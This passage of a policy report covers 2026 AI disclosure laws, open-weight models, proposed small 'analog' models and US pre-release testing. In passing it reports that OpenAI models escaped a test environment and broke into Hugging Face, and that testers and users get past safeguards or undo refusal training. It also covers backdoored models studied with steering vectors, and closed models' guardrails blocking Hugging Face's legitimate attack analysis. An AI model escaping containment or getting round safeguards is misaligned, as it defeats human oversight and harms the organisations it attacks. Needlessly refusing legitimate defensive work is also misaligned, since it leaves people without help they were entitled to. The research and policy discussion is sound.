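In March 2026 members of Congress proposed the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, under which large developers would publish information about their models' training data, training methods and capabilities. Americans for Responsible Innovation supported it, and its spokesman Chris MacKenzie told Bloomberg Government that transparency gives companies an incentive to "race to the top" on safety (*AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*). By September the group was more doubtful, and wrote with other organisations in a letter to Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

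Studies of older disclosure laws give some support to both positions. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared 18 such policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007) and found that success depends on several steps. People must understand the information and use it in decisions they already make, such as where to eat or invest. The organisation that disclosed it must then notice their reaction and respond by reducing the problem, rather than just making its figures look better. If any step fails, the law has little effect beyond producing documents.

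Disclosure seems to have worked for drinking water. A 1996 law made American water suppliers report to customers every year on contaminants and any violations of safety standards, and larger suppliers had to post the report to each household. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. They estimated that having to post the reports cut the larger suppliers' violations by 30 to 44 per cent, and their more serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent. Few households can change their water supplier, so the pressure was probably political or reputational. Unlike most AI disclosures, the reports could be judged against limits already set by law, so customers could see a violation without understanding chemistry.

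Restaurant hygiene grades are a more famous success, but the evidence for them has not held up as well. Los Angeles began making restaurants display grades in 1998, and Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) estimated that this reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20 per cent. Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) re-examined this with better data and found no such effect. A large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades began, so illness later fell even in nearby counties that had not changed their rules.

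Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure usually fails. Most people do not want to study a complicated subject before every decision, they often misunderstand what they read, and each new notice leaves them less attention for the others. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think legislators keep passing such laws because disclosure looks cheap and offends few people. Their argument applies well to AB 2013's summaries for consumers, but less well to confidential reports for a regulator whose staff read them as part of their job.

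Disclosure can also make conduct worse. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more than advisers who kept it secret, and the people guessing did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The advisers may have felt that the warning gave them permission to exaggerate. The experiment is distant from AI regulation, but a developer that has published a warning about its model might likewise feel freer to release it.

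Little of the evidence from AI itself concerns published documents. Charnock and colleagues support the claim that transparency improves safety by citing a researcher from the testing organisation METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. They also note that British and American government testers found ways past unreleased safety filters, which Anthropic and OpenAI then strengthened. These examples show the value of letting skilled outsiders inspect a system, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a company would have found or fixed the same faults because it had to publish a report.

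The water study is more encouraging, but its evidence is for disclosure combined with a standard. SB 53 sets no such common limit, and its first year has been too short to show whether criticism from readers of the safety plans is enough without one. Americans for Responsible Innovation would add federal minimum standards for safety frameworks and have government examiners check both the frameworks and the developers' conduct. Those standards would supply the missing limit, but officials would first have to agree on one, which is much harder for a language model than for lead in water.

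### The cost to start-ups

Start-ups complain that disclosure rules cost them proportionately more than their large competitors. A company has to find out which rules apply, keep records, pay lawyers to check each statement and repeat the work when the model changes. If this cost $500,000 a year, it would take 0.01 per cent of revenue at a company with sales of $5 billion, but 10 per cent at one with sales of $5 million. Some proposals would also require expensive measurements. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the tests they recommend for AI research ability are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power, though the largest developers already report results from them.

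Supporters of disclosure usually reply by proposing a size threshold like the one in SB 53. The federal transparency bill would also protect small deployers and researchers, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026). The August proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover only developers that had both trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A small business that adapted someone else's model would therefore normally have nothing to file.

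Frontier laws use a threshold to spare small companies, which answers most of the complaint that the laws burden them. AB 2013 applies to developers of any size, but the training data summaries it requires can be short. As training becomes more efficient, small companies could build dangerous models that fall below the threshold. A regulator could lower the threshold to catch them, but that would gradually cover more of the small companies it was meant to spare.

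Start-ups also stand to gain from disclosure by others. Many build products on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and an unannounced change to a filter can break those products. A rule that made the largest developers announce such changes would cost most start-ups nothing, and would spare them from learning of the changes through customer complaints.

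## Disclosing the model itself: open weights and small substitute models

A start-up that runs a model's downloaded weights on its own computers doesn't have to worry about unannounced changes, because its copy stays the same until the start-up alters it. Open weights also solve several other problems that documents don't, but a developer cannot take the weights back if the model turns out to be dangerous. A 2025 proposal would make developers publish a much smaller model trained in the same way, which is meant to keep some of the benefits without that risk.

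### What weights allow that documents do not

Outside testers can do more with a copy of a model's weights than with access to a hosted service. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026). Between those dates, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hosted version. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of tests, so they had to estimate the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The security company Irregular ran its own copy of the model. Its report, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, covers three sets of tests, including open-ended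 searches for flaws in real software.

Researchers can also study how a downloaded model works internally. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy statement from the American developer Thinking Machines, cites several discoveries that depended on this. Researchers found, for example, that a model's refusals could depend on a single pattern in its internal activity and on the first few tokens of its answer, facts they would not have learned from a safety framework.

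Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can also adapt it and use it privately. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their guardrails blocked the work because it involved real attack code and the services could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours rather than days, without sending sensitive data to anyone else. A closed developer could have offered the same help by approving Hugging Face in advance for a version with looser guardrails, but a company seldom knows beforehand that it will need one.

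### Why a developer cannot take weights back

The export-control order that suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 would have achieved much less against an open-weight model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. If it had already published the weights, it could have closed its own service, but downloaded copies would have kept working.

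Users who download a model can also avoid its guardrails. They can run it without filters or monitoring, and further training can undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. CAISI warned in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that users who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist manipulative prompts.

Thinking Machines therefore did not count refusals as a lasting protection when it decided whether to publish its model Inkling. It trained variants to comply with harmful requests and measured how much they could help with weapons and cyberattacks. The variants gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models could provide. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release, and the company concluded that publishing the model was unlikely to add material risk.

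This is the right kind of test for an open release, because it measures the model that a determined criminal would end up with. But if a model is compared only with those already available, every release raises the baseline for the next. Ten developers could each correctly say that their own release added little risk, even if the ten releases together added a lot. If one of them released a dangerous model, every other model of similar ability would then pass the same comparison. Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models come closer to the frontier.

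Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model might be a more durable protection. Early research suggests that developers can filter documents about biological and chemical weapons from the training data without harming unrelated abilities. A strong enough model might still work out the missing facts, so Thinking Machines treats this as an open research question.

### Open weights with little documentation

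People cannot determine a model's training data from its weights, so xAI can fight California's training-data law while planning to publish the weights of its Grok models, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. In another example, Willison (2026) reports in *Inkling* that Thinking Machines trained the Inkling model on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, but that the document about its training data contains "almost nothing of interest".

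The usual place for such information is the model card, a page that describes a model's abilities, limits and intended uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a card, and 75 per cent had sections or fields about safety, but these often contained only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, without describing any test or the conditions in which the safeguards failed. More popular models were no better documented than others. The sample includes many older and smaller models, so it is a better guide to everyday practice than to practice at the frontier.

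Developers also rarely explain how they used other models to build theirs. A developer can train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation, or use another model to judge its drafts. Someone who downloads the resulting model cannot tell which faults it may have inherited. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require some disclosure of risks, but Chae and colleagues point out that these duties mainly apply above high compute thresholds, which most open-weight models do not reach.

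Only 21 per cent of the models came with an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. These policies may have little legal force, because most of the 500 models use standard open-source licences, which grant broad rights to use and modify the model and allow almost no restrictions on use. Alibaba, for example, has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the model cards and licences do not mention it. Developers also have few practical ways to find out how people use downloaded copies.

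### The proposal for a small "analog" model

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that any laboratory releasing a frontier model be required to publish a small model of similar design, trained on the same data and with the same objectives. The laboratory would finish training the small model by distilling the large one into it. The aim is to give researchers weights they can study without forcing companies to give away their best models.

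The analog would have between 0.5 and 5 per cent as many parameters (individual weights) as the frontier model, or 5 billion to 50 billion for a model with a trillion. The range is wide partly so that rivals cannot work out the exact size of the original. The laboratory would have to publish the analog one to three months after deploying the frontier model, to allow time to check for dangerous behaviour. The release would include a model card, a general description of the training data, and either the training scripts or enough documentation to repeat the training.

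The scheme would be voluntary in the first year. After that, regulators could fine a laboratory that failed to comply, publicise the failure, or suspend its future releases. National AI safety institutes could audit the laboratory's reports. Such a law would suit fast technical change better than a fixed test, because researchers could devise new experiments on each analog without waiting for a regulator's approval.

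Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1 per cent of the cost of training a frontier model. This estimate is probably too low. If two models are trained on the same data, the computation needed to train them is roughly proportional to their size, so an analog within the proposed limits should take 0.5 to 5 per cent of the original's computation. On a training budget of $100 million, that would be $500,000 to $5 million. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge this proportionality but expect savings from shared data preparation and software, which would not reduce the computation. A company that can train a frontier model could afford even $5 million.

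### Whether findings on small models carry over

The proposal depends on the claim that safety methods developed on a small model also work on a large one. Its main evidence concerns steering vectors, sets of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to make a behaviour more or less likely.

Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues (2025) began with a half-billion-parameter model with a back door, which made it misbehave whenever a prompt contained a trigger. They found a steering vector that almost eliminated the misbehaviour. They trained a small network to translate one model's internal activity into another's, and used it to move the vector to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. Misbehaviour fell from nearly 100 per cent to below 5 per cent. Transferred vectors for other behaviours, such as refusing requests and flattering the user, usually worked almost as well as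 vectors made for the larger model.

Andrew Lee and colleagues (2025) moved seven steering vectors from models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, again with similar effects. A plausible explanation for these results is that models trained on similar data come to represent the world in similar ways. An analog should benefit from this more than most small models, because it shares its training data with the original.

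The first difficulty is scale. The larger models in these steering experiments were at most eight times the size of the smaller ones, whereas a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. Both experiments also used only models much smaller than a frontier model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 350 times as many as the largest model that Lee and colleagues steered.

Moving a vector also requires access to both models. An outside researcher could find a promising method on the analog, but only the developer could adapt it to the frontier model and check that it worked. The public would again depend on the developer's account of the result.

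A more serious problem for testing is that a small model may lack the ability that makes the large one dangerous. In the government tests, Kimi K3 did not take full control of its target by running its own code there in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable American models did so in 20 on average. These models come from different companies, so this is not a direct test of analogs. But someone who had tested only the weaker model would have had little warning of what the stronger ones could do. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours may appear only in the largest models and that research on transfer is still at an early stage.

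The analog could also differ from the large model in other ways. Oozeer's team studied a planted back door with a known trigger, but a frontier model may have faults that nobody has thought to look for. Distillation may not copy a fault that appears only in rare situations, because the analog learns from a limited set of the large model's answers. To protect its reputation, a company could also make the analog behave better than the large model.

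If defences carry over from a small analog to a large model, some attacks probably will too, so a criminal could practise on the analog without the developer noticing. The proposed security review before publication would help, but the proposed compulsory output filters would not, since anyone who downloads the analog can run it without them.

The proposal cites Meta's Llama models as evidence that small open models help research. More than 60 peer-reviewed studies used versions of Llama for safety work, and some of the resulting tools later transferred to closed models. But Meta published the Llama models themselves, not small copies of a closed model, so this is better evidence for open weights in general than for small substitute models. All four researchers behind the proposal, including Oozeer, work at the AI company Martian.

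An analog would therefore be more useful for research than for inspection. If researchers find a fault in it, the developer has good reason to look for that fault in the frontier model, but the frontier model may still be dangerous even if they find none in the analog.

### Public release and confidential access

Some benefits of open weights can be had without publishing the weights. Thinking Machines recommends widening access in stages, so that defenders can prepare and developers can learn from each stage before deciding on the next. At one stage, outsiders could retrain a model on the developer's computers without receiving a copy. At another, vetted researchers would study its internal workings under controlled conditions. The table compares the main forms of access.

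| Form of access | What it allows | What it risks or lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights for the public | Anyone can test, study, alter and keep the model | Nobody can withdraw it or enforce its guardrails |
| Analog model for the public | Anyone can study a related model | Results may not apply to the original; attacks may transfer |
| Retraining on the developer's computers | Users can adapt the model, and testers can probe its limits | More room for misuse than a chatbot; the developer can watch users and remove them |
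| Full weights for vetted researchers | Close study of the real model | Selection may be unfair; a researcher may leak or lose a copy |
| Full weights for a regulator | Checks of the developer's tests, including tests without guardrails | The public must trust the regulator, which needs skilled staff and strong security |

Confidential access preserves the most important safety benefit, because inspectors can examine the frontier model itself. They could do so on the developer's machines, which would avoid creating another copy that could be stolen. The EU's AI Act already gives regulators some inspection powers.

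However, vetting researchers reduces their independence. A developer that chooses its own researchers can leave out its critics, and even a regulator will approve only a limited number of people. The person who finds a fault in a public model may be a student whom no committee would have picked. Confidential access also would not have helped Hugging Face, which needed a model it could run at short notice on private data.

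A government could combine these forms of access. Inspectors would examine the full model before release, vetted researchers would study it afterwards, and the developer would publish a small analog for everyone else. This would cost more than any one measure, but it avoids relying on a small model in place of a proper inspection.

### Laws that protect weights and code

As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to require developers to publish a frontier model's weights. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models but left the choice to the developer, as Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported. Several laws instead encourage developers to keep weights secure. SB 53, for example, makes large developers explain how they protect their unreleased weights, and SB 1047 would have required them to protect the weights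 from the start of training.

The wording of SB 53 does not directly contradict compulsory publication, since a developer can guard the weights until the day it publishes them, but the purposes of the two requirements conflict. Lawmakers worry about theft because a thief could run the model without its guardrails, and compulsory publication would let everyone do the same. A government could reasonably impose both requirements only if something changed before publication, such as a test showing that the model was safe to release, or enough progress elsewhere to make it harmless by comparison.

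Export controls raise the same problem. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced controls on the weights of the most capable closed models, but King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* notes that open-weight models were exempt. A law that forced a developer to publish its model's weights would therefore have removed the model from these controls. The department began to rescind the rule in May 2025, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*.

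Upadhyay and colleagues want to enforce their proposal in the United States through the Export Control Reform Act. This is an odd choice because the act is meant to restrict exports of sensitive technology, whereas an analog would be available worldwide. Congress would probably have to create a new power.

Trade agreements also limit what governments can require developers to disclose. Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) forbids each country to demand access to source code owned by a person from another member country, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software. A regulator or court may still demand either for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, provided there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. Other parts of the agreement contain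 broader exceptions, including one for essential security.

The article would not stop the United States from making an American company publish its own model, but it could help that company resist a similar demand from Canada or Mexico. It is unclear whether the article covers weights, because the text does not mention them and they are numbers produced by training rather than source code written by programmers. The analog proposal might come closer to a breach because it asks for training scripts, which are source code, though a company could supply documentation instead. Confidential inspection fits the exception for regulators much better than publication does, at least when the regulator is examining a particular model. A standing duty to hand over the code of every model would be harder to defend.

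### The 2026 dispute over open-weight models

The political argument in 2026 was about whether to restrict voluntary releases of model weights, not whether to require release. Chinese companies had been publishing strong models, and Uren cites a UK AISI finding that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the frontier. Kimi K3 then narrowed the gap for some purposes. It completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks.

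On 24 July 2026, a large group of companies published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). They argued that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They conceded that developers lose control of weights after release, but opposed prohibition and "premature restrictions". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including OpenAI, which signed late. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as opposing open models.

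The chip maker Nvidia made a similar case when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with many of the same companies. It wants governments to treat open models as defensive assets, and cites the Hugging Face attack as proof that defenders need them. Nvidia accepts that criminals can misuse open models, but points out that they can misuse closed ones too. However, the developer of a closed model can block criminals it discovers.

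Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a written statement that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models, and described those without dangerous abilities as a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect Anthropic from competition without stopping criminals. He wants compulsory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and admits that this would work only if China took part. He also doubts that wide access always favours defenders, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine could take years.

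Both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit from rules that made open ones harder to release. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that such rules could become regulatory capture, in which large companies use regulation to keep out competitors. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, so it gains when more organisations host their own. Nvidia's argument about defenders is strongest for software, which a company can repair soon after finding a flaw. Amodei's example is stronger for biology, where defence takes much longer than attack.

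Some researchers and policy groups have looked for a position between a ban and unrestricted release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe?* suggests that some weights might in future be available only to verified users. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* opposes a ban on Chinese models because it would invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* is stricter, arguing that a safety review means little unless the government bans dangerous models that fail it.

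The American government has tried to support open models while punishing what it regards as theft. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) praised open models for serving start-ups, academic research, and organisations that cannot send sensitive data to an outside provider. In an April 2026 memo quoted by MeriTalk, the White House's science office wrote that there was "nothing open about supposedly open models" made by malicious copying. In July the office's director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of covert, large-scale distillation of American models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that he also defended legitimate distillation as vital to open innovation.

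In August the White House gave companies its plan for testing frontier models before release, which excludes American open-weight models. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the process is voluntary and that the government does not plan to publish the framework. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relaying American press reports, says officials may still review an open-weight model later if its abilities improve sharply. Open-weight models are the ones that most need testing before release, because their publication cannot be undone if a later review finds a danger, though the exemption makes some sense while they trail the best closed models.

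By October 2026 the US government had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor put their makers on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. Members of Congress had proposed narrower limits on government purchases. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from listed Chinese companies or models substantially derived from them. To apply the rule to derived models, officials would need to know how a developer had made its model, which Chae and colleagues found developers rarely disclose.

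## Government testing before release in the United States

The federal review that exempts American open-weight models grew out of Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Mythos from the public. Mythos could reportedly find on its own thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems. According to CSIS, this led the Trump administration, which had focused on removing AI rules, to consider reviewing the most capable models before release. The government now has testing agreements with several leading developers, but they are voluntary, and no federal law lets officials stop a release simply because a model failed a test.

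### From Mythos to the June order

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, described the strictest version of the idea. He said the administration was studying an order under which developers could release future models with serious security implications only "after they've been proven safe". Such an approval power would be demanding because developers would have to show that their models were safe, rather than the government having to show that they were dangerous.

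The draft that President Trump was due to sign on 21 May was already much milder, asking developers to cooperate voluntarily. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14. Trump cancelled the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. According to PBS, Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

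On 2 June he signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, without a ceremony. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a review in four steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how strong a model's hacking abilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests behind this decision are secret.
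2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners use the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The last step resembles Anthropic's limited release of Mythos. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although press reports and law firms often describe them as running up to public release. If the model then stayed with the partners for a month, the government could have seen it two months before the public did.

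The developer still decides whether to release the model. The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It does not oblige anyone to submit a model, set a standard that a model must meet, or penalise a developer who ignores the findings. It also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at finding software flaws.

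Some people in the industry were still uneasy. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for technology companies, but thought the order was otherwise practically unchanged. He noted that people still feared a voluntary system would later become compulsory. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) similarly observed that the order was voluntary in form but created a substantial system for reviewing models. Congress could build on that system if it ever wanted to require testing.

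### A review framework that the public cannot read

Officials had 60 days to turn the order into a working arrangement with developers. On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline, but it would not describe the resulting framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classified the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework, which observers had expected to read. The framework should set out how the government protects developers' secrets, who may see a model, and which partners get early access. An official told Axios that the government did not have to broadcast something just because it was unclassified.

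The next day, companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington to review the plan. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do well on questions it had seen. But that is not a reason to keep the public from knowing how long a review lasts or what officials do with the results.

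Secrecy also affects competition. Axios reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. Smaller developers were unhappy with the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), and much of the industry did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. Semafor noted that a company outside the briefings might have to decide whether to take part without having read the terms. Large firms can therefore gain an advantage by helping to write the terms of the review, even though it is voluntary.

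The government began reviewing models before the framework was ready. It worked closely with OpenAI ahead of the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave it early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. Semafor expected the framework to mirror these reviews. Forlini also counts the June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as an example of government review. After those controls, the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned. This process resembled government approval much more closely than anything in the June order did.

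### What the federal testing centre does

The NSA handles the classified tests, and a civilian office in the Commerce Department leads the unclassified ones. The office began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more attention to the potential of commercial AI, as Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

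The centre's latest name change probably follows from an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, the new term keeps the old legal definition for now. The new name therefore does not limit the centre to superhuman systems.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in 2026, around the time the White House was considering its order. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent agency, describes the centre's current duties in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The table compares the agreements with the June order.

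| Step | CAISSI's agreements | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Voluntary; the 2024 agreements covered major new models before and after release | Voluntary, with protection for the developer's secrets |
| What officials test | Hacking, biological and chemical risks, in unclassified tests | Hacking, in classified tests |
| Time allowed | No general limit in NIST's description | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
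| Publication | At the centre's discretion | No duty to publish |
| After a bad result | The developer decides what to do | The developer decides what to do |

In an early case under the agreements, the American and British institutes tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024 and gave the company their findings before its release. American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, using methods that were already public. Anthropic released the model in October and the institutes published their report in November, so the public learned of the weakness about a month after it could use the model. Many customers may not have minded the delay, because the model was much less capable than those of 2026, but a month would matter for a model like Mythos.

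More recently the centre has published little about individual American models. Since the 2025 renaming, the assessments of named models that NIST lists have covered Chinese ones, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. One likely reason is that the centre can examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission and publish the results without having to protect a partner's secrets. As a result, Americans cannot read their government's findings on most of the models they use at work.

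The centre also has two roles that may conflict. It looks for dangers in American models, but its duties include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Publishing an alarming result about an American model could make the second task harder. This is a reason to separate testing from trade promotion, although it does not show that the centre has ever suppressed a finding.

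A bad test result can still lead to improvement, as it did when Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their filters. But if a developer disagreed with the testers and went ahead with a release, officials could not stop it under the June order or the testing agreements, which are voluntary. They would have to persuade the company or use another law, as they did with export controls in June. After Fable 5, a developer may treat a request to wait as close to an order, even if it is voluntary under the framework.

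### The two Senate efforts of September 2026

In September, Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar tried to write a clearer power into law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the draft, drawing on a Reuters report that relied on unnamed aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

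Two weeks later another bipartisan group of senators, Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, took the opposite approach and announced a transparency bill. According to Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, the bill would require disclosures from certain AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, would enforce it.

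| | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Coons, Britt, Schatz and Lankford |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks | Disclose information |
| Who it covers | Developers of the most advanced models | Certain AI companies |
| Enforcement | Government may block a release, subject to challenge in court | FTC enforces the disclosures |
| Status in late September | Talks at a standstill, with no bill introduced | Announced on 24 September |

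The first Senate draft is considerably stricter than California's SB 53 and closer to SB 1047. It goes further than SB 1047, which left it to a judge to stop an unsafe model, because the government could apparently block the model first and leave the company to challenge the decision in court.

The FTC is a sensible choice for the second bill if the main worry is that companies will make false statements, because it has long experience with deceptive advertising. It has much less experience with biological weapons, so it could more easily punish a company for lying about a test than judge whether the result was dangerous. The two bills could also work together, with developers required to publish their findings while government experts repeat the most sensitive tests in private.

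Negotiators disagreed mainly about who should run the tests in the first bill. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Officials need reliable information to use a power to block unsafe models. If developers ran every test themselves, a company could choose easy tests and leave officials with no grounds to act.

The talks stalled within weeks. Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By the next day, they were again divided over how far it should go (Gold, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that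 any committee vote would have to come between the election and the new Congress. Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must start again.

Anthropic was reportedly one obstacle. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a Punchbowl report that the company wanted developers to disclose their systems' risks publicly, and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek or impose injunctions. Dario Amodei has called for compulsory testing before release, but a company can consistently favour a test with a known end and oppose a power that lasts as long as its product is on sale. Two of Anthropic's models had also just come off the market under an order from the same department.

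A third bill, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, would more directly require tests of frontier models before deployment and would set up a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

On the day the Senate talks were reported to have stalled, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list its six signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its message to the companies as "police yourselves". The accord may improve the companies' conduct, but it makes a statute seem less urgent without providing what a statute would add.

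### Overriding state laws

The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft would also override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. Congress can do this because federal law prevails over state law where the two conflict or where Congress has reserved a subject for itself. The president cannot do so by executive order alone. In December 2025 Trump instead created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and outlined limits on federal funds for states with laws he considers onerous. In March 2026 his administration recommended a light-touch national law.

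In 2025 Congress dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. A House draft from June 2026, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would override such laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

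Developers reasonably complain about following different rules in different states, though the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are so similar that the cost is probably modest for companies of their size. What the states would get in exchange for giving up their own laws matters more. A federal law with compulsory testing and a power to block releases would protect Californians from catastrophic risks better than SB 53 does, but one that only required companies to publish safety plans would add little to SB 53 and could end the annual audits that Illinois has just introduced.

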